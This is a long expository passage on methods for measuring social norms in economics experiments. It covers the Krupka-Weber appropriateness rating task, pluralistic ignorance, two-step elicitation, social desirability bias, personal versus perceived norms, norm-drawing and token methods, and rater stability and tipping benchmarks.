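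Eighty-seven percent agreed with the statement, but the average guess was 63 percent, and 72 percent of the men guessed too low for their own session. The median guess was 67 percent, so a typical man in the hotel believed that most of the others agreed with him, though by a smaller majority than the real one. This is a milder misperception than the one Görges and Nosenzo cite the study as showing, a widespread belief that Saudi society condemns women's employment. A mistaken belief about others' opinions reverses the modal answer only if it leads most people to misjudge which view the majority holds. If these men had done a rating task with only "appropriate" and "inappropriate" as answers, most would probably have ticked "appropriate", and the modal answer would have matched private opinion.

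Some later guesses did fall below half. Three to five months afterwards, the researchers phoned the men and asked how many of 30 randomly chosen neighbours would agree with the statement. Men who had received no information about others' answers guessed 44 percent on average. The researchers did not pay for these guesses, which concerned neighbours in general rather than the people in the room.

The study also tested whether such beliefs affect behaviour. Before the men left the hotel, a randomly chosen half saw a chart of how the men in their session had answered. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had seen the chart, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of the others. By the time of the phone calls, 16 percent of the wives of men who had seen the chart had applied for a job outside the home, compared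 with 6 percent of the other wives. Slightly more were also working outside the home (9 percent against 7), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

A change in the men's own opinions is unlikely to explain most of the chart's effect, because the effect was the same among men who had already supported women's right to work. These men seem to have held back because of what they thought others would think. The researchers did not ask for the men's own opinions again, so the chart could still have changed some of those opinions.

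A gap on one question need not extend to related ones. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* asked students at King Saud University in Riyadh the same question and largely confirmed that people underestimate support, but questions about how a woman's job affects her family produced markedly different patterns.

### Asking for both opinions

To find such a gap, a researcher has to ask people what they believe themselves as well as what they think others believe. Cristina Bicchieri and the economist Erte Xiao introduced the two-step method for doing this in 2009, for a dictator game. Plaß reports that they first asked dictators whether dictators should split the money about equally, and then asked them to estimate how many of the dictators in the room had said yes.

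Of the 100 invented respondents, the first question would show that 70 accept keeping $7, and the second that 80 believe most others don't. The researcher would see that those 80 are mistaken. The method also pays different people than the rating task does. Respondents now have to match the others' private opinions, so the right guess is "appropriate", and the 20 who judged the others correctly earn the money.

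In Plaß's experiment with a real dictator game, 59 percent of the 438 participants personally considered an equal or nearly equal split "very appropriate", but only 39 percent guessed that this was the most common opinion. Of the 108 who were also asked about giving just 25p or 50p out of £2.50, 10 percent found this appropriate themselves, while 28 percent guessed that most others did. Participants therefore underestimated how much others cared about fair sharing, but most still knew which side the majority was on. A rating task would probably have given the right direction here but understated the strength of private opinion.

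People asked both questions may not answer them separately. Reitmann, Mahé and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring social norms*, also studied attitudes to women working, and paid only half of their sample for accurate guesses about others. They found that both men and women needed the payment to distinguish their own beliefs from what they thought others believed. In a similar survey without payment, pluralistic ignorance could go unnoticed because people would give their own opinion twice. This may depend on the setting, since in a national survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, unpaid guesses about other men's private beliefs were very similar to paid guesses about their answers.

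Both questions can also be about more than the majority view. Bicchieri and Xiao asked for a number of people, and Panizza, Dimant and colleagues developed a drawing task in *Measuring Norm Pluralism and Tolerance* to detect coexisting normative beliefs.

### Private opinions that nobody can check

The weak point of the two-step method is its first question, which is unpaid because researchers have nothing to check a private opinion against. Someone who wants to look generous can condemn keeping $7 without losing any money. This tendency to give answers that make one look good is called social desirability bias.

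Görges and Nosenzo point out that the bias can carry over into the second step. Suppose that 40 of the 70 people who accept keeping $7 are embarrassed to admit it and call it inappropriate. The first step then records 70 people against keeping $7 and 30 in favour. The 80 who guess that most people called it inappropriate are now correct and earn the bonus. Because reported opinions and guesses agree, the researcher concludes that the group has an ordinary norm which most members endorse, and misses the fact that most of them privately accept keeping $7, which the method is supposed to reveal.

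Görges and Nosenzo think the problem may be worse when the same people answer both questions, because people who have just shaded their own answer can more easily imagine that others did the same. But answering both may also help people see how the questions differ.

In their 2024 paper *Measuring Norms*, Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough tried to induce social desirability bias. They asked people for their personal opinions about a variant of the dictator game. In one condition, third parties monitored the respondents and might punish them, which gave respondents a reason to misreport what they thought was right. The threat of punishment had a relatively small effect on their answers, and it was not statistically significant.

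This result is reassuring, but it does not rule out the bias in other settings. An exploratory analysis suggested that it matters whether people are aware that they could gain by misreporting. Respondents and third parties in the experiment had different information, which may have affected how the respondents saw the threat. People answering questions about sex or religion in a village where everyone knows them may recognize the threat without prompting. Plaß takes the experiments to show that the method is not in itself prone to the bias. The researchers are more cautious, and advise anyone studying sensitive local norms to watch for conditions that make the bias likely.

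Bursztyn and colleagues used a different check, designed to let men answer honestly without revealing their opinion. In the national survey of about 1,500 men, half received a list of four statements, including the one about women's work, and reported only how many they agreed with. The other half received the same list without that statement. The difference between the two average counts gives the share who agreed with it, which was 80 percent. When the second group then answered the question directly, 82 percent agreed, so the men's stated support seems to have been sincere. *The Social Desirability Atlas* warns, however, that common remedies for the bias can fail because they sometimes confuse people or make a topic seem more sensitive.

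### Personal opinion and behaviour

In *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, Bašić and Verrina (2024) tested whether people's private opinions help explain their behaviour, beyond what they expect others to approve of. First, 250 people in Cologne went online and rated the possible actions in four games. In one block, they rated each action according to the opinion of society, regardless of their own, and earned €0.30 for every match with the most common answer. In the other, they gave their own opinion, regardless of other people's, with no bonus. The order of the blocks was random, and both used a six-point scale and described appropriate behaviour as "correct" or "moral". About four weeks later, the same people played the games in a laboratory, which they had not known they would do.

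In the dictator game, the two ratings of an action were correlated at 0.72 but differed in half of all cases. Some of these differences must be noise, since a person who rated the same action twice on a six-point scale would not always give the same rating. It matters more whether the differences help predict what people do.

Bašić and Verrina assumed that person i values an action a according to

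Uᵢ(a) = β × money + γ × Sᵢ(a) + δ × Pᵢ(a),

where Sᵢ(a) is how appropriate the person thinks society finds the action and Pᵢ(a) is how appropriate the person finds it. Both run from −1 to 1. In their statistical model, people are more likely to choose actions with a higher value, and the weights β, γ and δ are the numbers that best fit the choices.

When decisions were private, the estimated weights in the dictator game were 0.727 for each euro, 0.734 for society's opinion and 1.399 for the person's own. Since one step up the six-point scale adds 0.4 to a rating, these weights imply that dictators would give up about 77 cents for an action they personally rated one step higher, and about 40 cents for one they thought society rated one step higher. Both opinion weights differ significantly from zero, but they are too imprecise to show that personal opinion mattered more. Personal opinion also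 predicted choices in each of the other three games, including the ultimatum game, where the weight on society's opinion was not significant.

About half of the participants knew when they made their choices that they would later have to stand up, give their first name and read those choices out. In the dictator game, expecting this audience more than doubled the weight participants put on society's opinion and barely changed the weight they put on their own. This is good evidence that the ratings captured two different things, because an audience should make people care more about others' approval. But the pattern was less general than the role of personal opinion. The audience had no significant effect on either weight in the ultimatum game or in a game about punishing selfish dictators.

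For private choices, a model with money and personal opinion fitted better than one with money and society's opinion in all four games. When others would hear about the choices, the model with society's opinion fitted better in three of the four. In the private dictator game, the model was even better without society's opinion, according to one of the two standard measures that penalise extra complexity. Most dictator games are private, so a researcher who uses the rating task to explain them may be measuring the less informative of the two opinions. And since the two are correlated, an analysis that includes only perceived norms will probably attribute some of the influence of personal conviction to those norms.

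It is harder to show that personal opinions cause the choices. Participants were not randomly assigned their opinions, and someone who likes money may come to believe that keeping it is acceptable. Bašić and Verrina ruled out some simpler explanations. The results held when they excluded people who remembered the online session well, since those people might have been trying to act consistently. The results also held among new participants whose choices the experimenters could not connect with a name or face. Bašić and Verrina cite other experiments as evidence of a causal effect, in which asking people to think about what they believed was moral changed what they did next. D'Adda, Dufwenberg and colleagues also treat personal values and perceived norms as separate influences in *Social norms with private values* (2020). They found that perceived norms affected generosity in a variant of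 the dictator game.

The direction of the gap varies, so researchers can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to the ratings. In Bašić and Verrina's dictator game, people tended to find selfish choices more acceptable than they thought society did. But when the recipient was a charity, people were stricter about keeping money than they thought society was.

Even in an ordinary dictator game, Plaß's participants were stricter than they expected others to be. They answered in the same session in which they divided the money, most of them just afterwards, so some may have wanted to appear fair. Plaß also asked about the views of the other participants, whereas Bašić and Verrina asked about those of society. Neither study shows which of these differences was responsible.

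### Appropriate, fair and moral

Bašić and Verrina kept the standard of judgement the same and changed whose opinion people gave. A rating can also change because people apply a different standard. Veselý's 270 students rated every offer in the ultimatum game twice, once for social appropriateness and once for fairness. Both times they had to give the rating they thought would be most common, so only the standard differed. The table shows the averages for the group that could earn a bonus, converted to the scale from −1 to 1.

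| Offer out of $10 | Appropriateness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −0.94 | −0.95 |
| $1 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| $3 | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| $5 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| $6 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| $7 | 0.43 | −0.03 |
| $8 | 0.17 | −0.36 |
| $10 | −0.01 | −0.61 |

Ratings of appropriateness and fairness are almost the same for offering nothing and for the equal split, but they diverge quickly for offers above half. An offer of $7 was rated moderately appropriate but neither fair nor unfair. Offering all $10 was rated clearly unfair, presumably to the giver, but students were about evenly divided on whether it was appropriate. Veselý found that the difference for offers above half was large and highly significant.

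Veselý described the ratings of low offers as approximately the same, and the difference there was only marginally significant. But that test also compared slopes, so it could miss a difference in the middle. At $3, appropriateness is 0.17 higher than fairness, a gap nearly as large as Krupka and Weber's typical difference between giving and taking.

These figures come from a game in which the other player can reject an offer, which gives proposers a selfish reason to be generous. Veselý's comparison with earlier studies suggests that dictator games are similar. In one dictator game study, participants judged gifts of more than about 70 percent of the money unfair, whereas in Krupka and Weber's study every gift of more than half received a positive average rating for appropriateness. The comparison is rough because the two studies had different participants and questions.

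Morality adds a third standard. A person might think that giving away all $10 is admirable, unfair to the dictator, and socially odd. Krupka and Weber don't ask respondents to separate these judgements, and their instructions mention moral and proper behaviour together. But good manners and morality can conflict. An employee who reports a popular colleague for theft may be doing the right thing even if the whole office resents it.

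When a dictator keeps everything, the standards mostly lead to similar ratings, so mixing them does little harm. Mixing them matters more for very generous gifts, which respondents have reason to rate low if they are thinking of fairness and high if they are thinking of kindness. The bonus encourages respondents to settle on the same standard, but the instructions do not specify which one. A low average rating therefore does not by itself show that people consider an action unfair or immoral, even if they are right about what others think.

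### When the gap is an error

Defenders of the rating task can reply that a social norm is by definition a shared perception, so none of this is a fault. On Görges and Nosenzo's definition, the 100 invented respondents do have a norm against keeping $7, and the ratings record it correctly. The 70 who privately accept keeping $7 show only that the norm has little private support.

Bursztyn and colleagues call their finding a misperceived norm, which implies that men's beliefs about the norm can be wrong. Görges and Nosenzo use "norm" differently, and would have to say that those beliefs make up the norm and that the men were wrong about one another's opinions. Which definition a researcher uses affects what counts as a measurement error, even though the data are the same.

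The Saudi experiment supports the defenders on one important point, because correcting men's beliefs about what others thought changed what the men did. Most of them already supported women's right to work. A survey of private opinion alone would have shown this overwhelming support, but it would not have explained why the men were reluctant to act on it.

The reply justifies the ratings only as a measure of perceived norms. In the invented case, a researcher could correctly report that most respondents expected others to call keeping $7 inappropriate. It would be false to report that most respondents thought keeping $7 was wrong, or that the group valued equality too much to accept it. Those are claims about people's values, and to support them the researcher would also need to ask for personal opinions. Görges and Nosenzo note that a question about personal opinions is easy to add to the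 rating task, although the answers would have the same weakness as the unpaid first step of the two-step method.

The distinction also matters for changing norms, because a norm that rests on a mistake about other people's opinions should be easier to remove than one that most people endorse. Accurate information may be enough. Görges and Nosenzo describe an example from the United Kingdom in early 2020, before the first pandemic lockdown. Most people personally approved of keeping their distance and not shaking hands, but believed that most others did not approve. When the lockdown became law, beliefs about others quickly moved into line with personal opinions, which had not changed. A rating task run before and after the law would probably have shown a sharp change in the norm, which a reader could easily have mistaken for a change in personal opinions.

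## Ratings when opinion is divided

Respondents disagreed widely about a dictator who gives away all $10, which the average rating of 0.18 doesn't show. The four answers, from lowest to highest, received 26, 13, 18 and 43 percent of responses, so only 18 percent of respondents chose "somewhat appropriate", the answer nearest to the average. The most common answer, "very appropriate", is no better as a summary, because 57 percent chose something else.

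Both figures describe opinion well for the equal split, which 83 percent of respondents called very appropriate and which averaged 0.87. Two respondents picked at random would have given it the same rating about 71 percent of the time. For the $10 gift, they would have agreed about 30 percent of the time, barely more than the 25 percent expected if everyone had answered at random.

### The same average from consensus and conflict

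A group that agrees and a group that is split can have the same average rating. The table shows two invented groups of 90 people rating the same action.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Very inappropriate | 0 | 30 |
| Somewhat inappropriate | 0 | 0 |
| Somewhat appropriate | 90 | 0 |
| Very appropriate | 0 | 60 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.94 |

A dictator can take the action without offending anyone in the first group, but a third of the second group will strongly object. Reporting the modal answer would be even more misleading, because the divided group would then seem to approve more strongly than the united one.

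The standard deviation does distinguish the two groups. In Krupka and Weber's data, it is about 0.31 for the equal split and 0.83 for the $10 gift. It measures how much people's answers differ, but they can differ for several reasons.

### Three reasons for a wide spread

People may follow different norms. Some respondents may come from circles that admire self-sacrifice and others from circles that find it foolish, and each may know their own circle's view well. Charness and colleagues cite survey evidence of such a conflict in games where people pay into a common pot. People held firm but incompatible views on whether fairness required equality, equity or the most efficient outcome.

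Respondents may also be unsure about a single norm. For example, few people have heard anyone judge a stranger who gave away everything. Two respondents who believe almost the same thing can then give opposite answers. One who sees a 55 percent chance that most others will approve ticks "appropriate", and one who sees a 45 percent chance ticks "inappropriate".

The third possibility is carelessness. Since 13 percent of respondents chose the least popular rating of the $10 gift, random ticking could account for at most 52 percent of that gift's ratings. The true figure is probably much lower, because nobody rated the equal split very inappropriate. If a tenth of the respondents had ticked at random in every row, about three of them would be expected to have done so. Some may have lost concentration by the $10 gift, which was the last row, but carelessness probably explains little of the spread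 in these data. It may explain much more in König-Kersting's data, where many participants could not recall their task.

Misunderstanding, which was common in the study by Huffman and colleagues, can have a similar effect. If some respondents give their own opinion and others predict the most common answer, the ratings may vary even when everyone agrees about the norm.

Researchers can't tell these causes apart if each person gives only one answer. A respondent who knows that opinion is divided can't say so, because she can tick only one box and does best to tick the one that most others will choose. If all 90 people in the second invented group knew how opinion was divided, they would all tick "very appropriate". The average would rise to 1 and the standard deviation would fall to 0, even though a third of them still objected. A narrow spread therefore doesn't prove consensus. By the same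 reasoning, people who hold different norms will produce a wide spread only if they don't know which norm is most common, or have different groups in mind when they answer.

Researchers can learn more by comparing each person's ratings across actions. If average ratings are high for both the equal split and the $10 gift, there may be one norm that allows both or two norms that each allow one, as Charness and colleagues point out. If there are two, people who rate the equal split highly should tend to rate the $10 gift low. Kimbrough, Krupka and their co-authors analyzed their pupils' ratings of the dictator game this way and found that the familiar average combined five types of profile. They acknowledged that such differences could come from mistakes or from uncertainty about which belief was most common.

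### What an unsure respondent reports

Lin (2026), in *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure*, offers a model of how people form a view of a norm that nobody knows for certain. Each situation has an appropriateness standard S, such as the right amount for a dictator to give. People share a rough idea of S, centred on μ, with variance ν_s. Each person i also has a private cue yᵢ, such as a gut feeling or a memory, which equals S plus a random error with variance ν_ε. The person's own opinion, rᵢ, is the best estimate of S from these two pieces of information:

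rᵢ = (1 − w)μ + w yᵢ, where w = ν_s / (ν_s + ν_ε).

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. It is high when people's shared idea is vague and their private cues are reliable.

To estimate what others think, the person has to guess their cues, and her best guess is her own estimate of S. But she also knows that the others will combine their cues with the shared idea, as she did. Her perceived norm is therefore

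(1 − w)μ + w rᵢ,

which is closer to the shared idea than her own opinion is. In the example below, the shared idea is that a dictator should give $4, and w is one half.

| | Person whose cue is $2 | Person whose cue is $6 |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | $3.00 | $5.00 |
| Perceived norm | $3.50 | $4.50 |
| Expectation of others' perceived norms | $3.75 | $4.25 |

The two people's answers move closer together at each step, although neither has learned anything new. The last row matters because people earn the matching bonus by guessing what others will guess. So close agreement in the rating task may come largely from a shared starting point, while people's private opinions differ much more.

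The model also shows how a group can misjudge its own opinions even when everyone reasons well. Suppose the standard in the example is really $6. In a large group, the cues then average about $6 and people's own opinions average $5, but perceived norms average only $4.50. Each person expects the others' opinions to be closer to the old shared idea than their own, so people underestimate how generous the others think a dictator should be. This could be one source of pluralistic ignorance. Lin cites an experiment with private signals in which people's beliefs about others' beliefs were closer to the starting point than their own beliefs were.

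Lin's model assumes that everyone is trying to estimate the same standard, so people disagree only because they have different information. It therefore can't represent two camps with different norms. It also concerns a single best amount, whereas respondents in the rating task judge all eleven amounts.

### Letting people spread their bets

Schmidt, who had earlier proposed letting respondents spread points over several answers, used the idea in 2025 to measure norm uncertainty. Charness and colleagues report that participants read about dictator games with only two options, such as keeping €15 and giving €5, or splitting the money equally. For each action, they distribute 100 tokens over the four usual ratings. They earn €0.20 for every token they placed on the rating that received the most tokens on average in their session, up to €20.

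Someone who is certain can put all 100 tokens on one rating, and someone who is unsure can divide them. But dividing them lowers the payment on average. A participant who gives "very appropriate" a 60 percent chance of winning and "somewhat appropriate" a 40 percent chance can expect €12 if she puts everything on the first, but only €10.40 if she splits her tokens 60 to 40. She gains from splitting them only if she dislikes risk. An unsure participant who is willing to take risks may therefore put all her tokens on one rating and seem certain, while a more cautious one with the same doubts divides hers.

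Schmidt found that people complied less with a norm when they were more uncertain about it. Attitudes to risk could in principle explain part of this relationship, if cautious people both spread their tokens and behave differently as dictators. But Charness and colleagues note that the result agrees with other experiments on norm uncertainty.

Uncertainty about a norm may also weaken the pressure to conform to it in politics. Fetzer, Hensel and colleagues (2026) studied this around Brexit in *Political Participation Under Uncertain Norms*. Learning that others were more uncertain about the norm changed people's political engagement, especially their support for the position that was less popular in their own camp, but barely changed their private beliefs about the norm.

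### Guessing the whole distribution

In Dimant's 2023 method, one group plays a game and says what one should do in it. A second group then distributes ten points over the possible actions according to how likely they think it is that someone in the first group recommended each one. The method rewards them for dividing their points when they are unsure. They can do the same for what the players actually did. In Dimant's game, each player could contribute between zero and four tokens to a common pot. A respondent who expects a tight norm concentrates the points on one amount, one who expects a loose norm spreads them widely, and one who expects a polarised norm puts them at the two ends of the range.

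The payment in dollars is

0.5 + p − 0.5 × (sum of the squares of all five shares),

where p is the share of points on the action that proves correct. Consider a respondent who thinks that zero and four are equally likely. If she puts all ten points on one of them, she earns $1 or nothing, and 50 cents on average. If she puts five points on each, she earns 75 cents either way. Dividing the points honestly is the best strategy for anyone who cares only about average earnings, though people who dislike risk may spread their points too widely.

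A respondent who puts five points at each end could still either know that opinion is split or expect most people to agree but not know on which amount. Dimant also asked respondents how confident they were in their answers, from 0 to 100 percent, which can help distinguish these two cases.

According to Charness and colleagues, the distributions people reported were strongly related to how people behaved in the game. In the underlying experiment, contributions varied more under a loose norm. Under a polarised norm, most people preferred an extreme contribution to a middle one, although the middle was less risky. But these were descriptive norms, about what others contribute, and people may react differently to a split over what is right.

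Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough developed a similar approach, the binarized scoring method, in *Measuring Norms*. It has two steps:

1. Each participant distributes 100 tokens over the available actions according to how morally worthy they personally consider each one.
2. Each participant predicts how ten other people, chosen at random, distributed their tokens on average. The closer the prediction, the higher the chance of winning a prize.

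The method identified established norms in everyday situations, as did the rating task and the two-step method. Charness and colleagues add that the method avoided the false consensus effect. But the rating task was less likely to find a norm where none existed and better predicted dictators' choices.

People also can't use tokens to express disapproval, as they can with ratings, because the minimum is zero. An action with no tokens may therefore be shameful or merely unremarkable. Because the first step is unpaid, people may also misreport their opinions on sensitive subjects, as they can in the two-step method.

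### Drawing several norms

Even a perfectly measured distribution of ratings for every action would not show which norms people hold. Half of a group may approve of giving $5, and half may approve of giving all $10. The same people might approve of both amounts, or two opposing camps might each approve of only one. Panizza and colleagues designed their norm-drawing task to show how people's judgments of different actions are related.

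A participant sees all the actions side by side and rates each as appropriate, inappropriate or neither. Her ratings form a line across the screen, which represents one possible norm. She can then draw up to nine more lines, one for each other view she thinks exists in the population. Finally, she divides 100 imaginary people among the lines to show how common she thinks each view is.

Her chance of winning a prize depends on how much her division overlaps with the average of everyone else's. For example, she might assign 60 people to an equality norm and 40 to a generosity norm, while the others on average assign 50 and 30 to those norms and 20 to a norm she did not draw. The overlap is the sum of the smaller numbers for each norm, 50 + 30 + 0 = 80, so she has an 80 percent chance of winning. Drawing a norm that nobody else draws, or leaving out one that others draw, lowers that chance.

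Panizza and colleagues gave this task to 820 Americans, using a dictator game with five possible divisions and a game in which one person chooses how to divide money among three people. In some versions, a charity replaced one of the recipients. Participants drew between four and five norms on average in every version. In the ordinary dictator game, only 15 percent drew a single norm, while 40 percent drew norms that conflicted completely over which actions were appropriate. Yet the average of all the drawings was very similar to the average profile from earlier rating tasks. That profile can therefore be an accurate average even if most people see several norms.

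Four or five norms may be too high a figure for everyday life, because inviting participants to draw up to ten suggests that there are several to find. Participants drew 130 of the 243 possible norms for the ordinary dictator game, and some of these were surely guesses or mistakes. But the drawings did not look random, since people chose some norms far more often than others.

Panizza, Dimant and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring norm pluralism and perceived polarization in US politics*, tested the task on issues where they already knew groups disagreed. They surveyed 996 Americans about seven political issues and did not mention parties to the participants who described the views of Americans in general. On immigration, the two views these participants thought most common resembled the Republican and Democratic norms others had given in a rating task. But they expected only 35 percent of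 Americans to hold either view, so they also saw much disagreement that did not follow party lines.

When other participants had to match Americans in general in the rating task, their average answers gave little sign of the split over immigration. The spread of their answers was more informative, because raters matched each other less often on the issues and in the groups where people in the drawing task reported more diverse views. Low agreement in an ordinary rating task is therefore a useful sign that several norms may exist, though it can't show what they are.

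### Why several norms may mean milder punishment

Panizza and colleagues expected people who see several norms to punish less. In their theory, people punish an action because they resent it, and the resentment equals the gap in appropriateness between that action and the most appropriate one available. Someone who sees several norms averages them before working out this gap. The table gives an invented example with two equally common norms, where "inappropriate" scores −1, "neither" 0 and "appropriate" 1.

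| | Equality norm | Generosity norm | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Split equally | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Give everything | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Resentment at keeping everything | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

Keeping everything is equally unacceptable under both norms. But a person who takes both into account resents it less than someone who considers only one, because no alternative has everyone's full approval. Panizza and colleagues also suggest that the same result could arise more simply, if people who see several norms apply whichever one calls for the least punishment.

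After the drawing task, participants received four or six points, worth 50 cents each, and could spend them to reduce a dictator's earnings. Most often they chose not to punish. People who had drawn only one norm, with a single best action, were more likely to punish actions that were not appropriate. They also spent 0.43 points (about 21 cents) more on punishing them (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.81 points).

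The researchers had registered this prediction in advance, and the result held when they included everyone who drew a single norm. But only about 140 people drew just one, and the researchers had not assigned them to see one norm. Strict people may both overlook other views and punish more readily. Drawing several norms just before the decision may also have reminded people that others would disagree with a punishment. The experiment supports a link between seeing several norms and tolerance, but does not establish which causes the other.

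### The burden on respondents

All of these methods take respondents more work than ticking one box per action. The political survey took about nine minutes with the rating task and 16 with the drawing task, for the same issues. A respondent rating the original dictator game with Schmidt's tokens would have to fill in 44 numbers instead of marking eleven crosses, which is one reason for using games with only two actions. Charness and colleagues consider the token methods somewhat less complex overall than the rating task, but the token methods' payment rules are hard to explain, and Schmidt's instructions needed many examples.

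The drawing task has to limit the number of actions and ratings. Eleven actions with four ratings allow more than four million drawings, so two participants would rarely produce the same one. Panizza and colleagues used a dictator game with only five actions, and they limited the scale to three ratings because their pilot studies suggested that people would find it harder to match each other with more ratings. But a scale with only one "inappropriate" rating would not record how strongly people disapprove, and differences in the strength of disapproval made up most of the contrast that Krupka and Weber found between giving and taking at $8.

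The extra effort is easiest to justify when a researcher expects rival norms or wants to explain behaviour that depends on them, such as punishment. For a study that mainly needs average ratings, a simpler precaution is to publish the full distribution of answers and ask respondents how sure they are of each answer. Many confident but conflicting answers would suggest that respondents hold different norms, while many hesitant answers would suggest that they are uncertain. However, respondents would have no financial reason to report their confidence honestly.

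## Changing who rates and who acts

If the rating task measures a norm, its results should stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the tasks in a session. They should also differ between groups that have different norms. Stability alone is weak evidence, because a task that produced the same ratings whatever the norm would also be stable.

Castillo, Choo and Grimm argue in *Do different people report the same social norms?* that if the task captures existing norms, the ratings should not depend on a rater's role in the game or on how much the rater cares about other people's payoffs.

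### Dictators, recipients and onlookers

After playing the game, dictators may rate actions more leniently and recipients more severely than people who haven't played. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in a paper subtitled *Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, tested this with 114 students at Maastricht University. Of these, 38 rated the give version without having played it. The other 76 had just played it, half as dictators and half as recipients, and the recipients knew what they had received. Students could earn €10 if their rating of one randomly drawn action matched that of one randomly drawn participant. Those who had played had to match someone in their own role.

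| Dictator keeps | Krupka and Weber | Onlookers | Dictators | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.80 | −0.81 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| 9 | −0.64 | −0.58 | −0.68 | −0.53 |
| 8 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.35 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

None of the differences between the three Maastricht groups was statistically significant, and the groups had the same most common answer for each of the eleven actions. The onlookers' ratings were also close to those of Krupka and Weber's American respondents.

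Dictators rated keeping €9 or €10 slightly more harshly than recipients did, even though they only had to agree with other dictators and could have settled on lenient ratings of selfish choices without losing money. Fallucchi and colleagues likewise found that only people who earned nothing for matching others favoured a rule that benefited them. Erkut and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Rustichini and Villeval, in which people whose choices had broken their own standards of fairness later adjusted those standards. People may change their private standards more easily than their ideas about what others approve of.

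However, the groups were small. By a rough calculation from the published shares, a comparison of two groups of 38 had only about an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 in the rating of keeping €8. Large distortions are unlikely given the results, but the experiment could have missed one as big as the usual contrast between giving and taking.

### Rating before or after playing

The order of the tasks matters when the same people both play a game and rate it. D'Adda, Drouvelis and Nosenzo (2016) studied this in *Norm Elicitation in Within-Subject Designs*, using a bribery game with 204 students in Birmingham. A firm could offer a bribe to a public official, who could accept it at a citizen's expense, and the citizen could then pay to punish them both. Half of the students played the game before rating how appropriate it is to offer a bribe, accept one, or punish either party, and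 the other half did the rating first.

Students who had not yet played rated offering a bribe at −0.80 on average. The average was −0.75 among those who had just played as firms, −0.65 among officials and −0.80 among citizens. The officials' more lenient rating came closest to statistical significance of the twelve comparisons of this kind, but it would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. However, students rated bribery in general, not the particular bribes they had offered or taken, so they could condemn it without fully applying that judgment to their own actions.

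D'Adda and colleagues also compared their results with results from Erkut and colleagues and from a study of discrimination. In all three studies, playing the game before rating shifted average ratings by at most a quarter of a standard deviation, and none of the shifts was statistically significant.

Rating first may have more effect on how people then play. Citizens who had already done the rating task spent more on punishing firms for the largest bribe, though the difference was only marginally significant. In a dictator game that Krupka and Weber ran in 2009, asking people about fairness before they chose raised giving by 0.8 standard deviations, although the question was not the usual rating task. D'Adda and colleagues therefore advise researchers who need both ratings and choices from the same people to collect the choices first.

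### The same pupils ten weeks later

Kimbrough and colleagues had pupils in Northern Ireland and Bogotá rate the dictator's choices twice, ten weeks apart. In between, the schools ran anti-smoking programmes, which had nothing to do with dividing money, so norms about sharing it should not have changed much in that time. The average ratings of giving nothing, half or everything did not change significantly. Ratings of gifts between £1 and £4 fell on average, but by no more than 0.10, or a quarter of one step on the six-point scale.

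Individual pupils' ratings changed much more than the averages did. The researchers had found five types of rating profile. In one, ratings fall steadily as the split becomes less equal. In another, all unequal splits are rated about equally wrong, and in a third, giving more is always rated better. According to the published counts, 53 percent of pupils had a different type of profile the second time. If the two sets of ratings had been unrelated, about 80 percent would have changed type, so the pupils' views persisted to some extent, but not strongly.

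Some of these changes must be noise, because a few slightly different ratings can move a pupil from one type to a similar one. But the changes were not completely random, since pupils in Northern Ireland were less likely to change type if many of their schoolmates had started with the same type. This could mean that pupils were learning from each other. If so, it did not help them earn the bonus for choosing the most common rating, which they did 43 percent of the time in the first survey and 44 percent in the second. In Bogotá, there was no clear sign of influence from schoolmates, and the rate fell from 38 to 35 percent.

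Adults' ratings may be more stable than adolescents'. Still, the results suggest that a group's average rating is much more reliable than an individual's. This is reassuring for comparisons between groups, but less so for studies that use each person's ratings to explain that person's behaviour.

These results also don't show that the stable average is a norm, because ratings based on the midpoint of the list would be just as stable.

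### Tipping and punctuality

A stronger test needs a situation in which an outside source has already recorded the norm. No such source exists for how much of $10 one should give an anonymous stranger in a dictator game, so researchers can only compare the ratings with other ratings, with dictators' choices or with their own intuitions. Krupka and colleagues therefore turned to punctuality and to tipping, which guidebooks describe country by country.

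The 155 participants were students at a business school in the north-eastern United States. The United States was the country of birth for 109 of them, and the other 46 were born in 18 other countries, including 15 in China. They read about someone with a $10 lunch bill and rated seven possible tips, from nothing to 20 percent. Each student rated the tips three times, first to match the ratings of another student at the university, then to match those of a student born in the same country, and finally to give a personal opinion, with no bonus.

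According to the guidebooks, the tipping norm was 12 percent in the United States and zero in China and Singapore. For the 42 students from countries with a lower norm than the American one, the average home-country norm was 3.5 percent. To compare the ratings with these figures, the researchers used the tip that each student rated highest, or the average if several tied.

When asked to match students at the university, foreign-born students put the best tip at 16.6 percent on average and US-born students put it at 16.7 percent. The foreign-born students seem to have known what their American classmates would say. When the 42 students had to match people from their own countries instead, their best tip was 3.1 percentage points lower. For all students, the best tip for the home country correlated at 0.40 with the guidebook figure. The layout of the list cannot explain these differences, since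 everyone saw the same seven tips and four answers.

The foreign-born students' personal opinions averaged 15.6 percent, significantly below their ratings for the university. Krupka and colleagues conclude that the matching task tracks the recorded norms better than personal opinions do. The evidence for this conclusion comes from the foreign-born students, because students born in the United States gave much the same answer either way.

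The ratings correctly implied higher tips in the United States than in the 42 students' home countries, but they understated the gap. The guidebooks imply a gap of 8.5 percentage points, almost three times the gap in the ratings. The ratings also put the best tip in the home countries at 13 to 14 percent, compared with 3.5 percent in the guidebooks.

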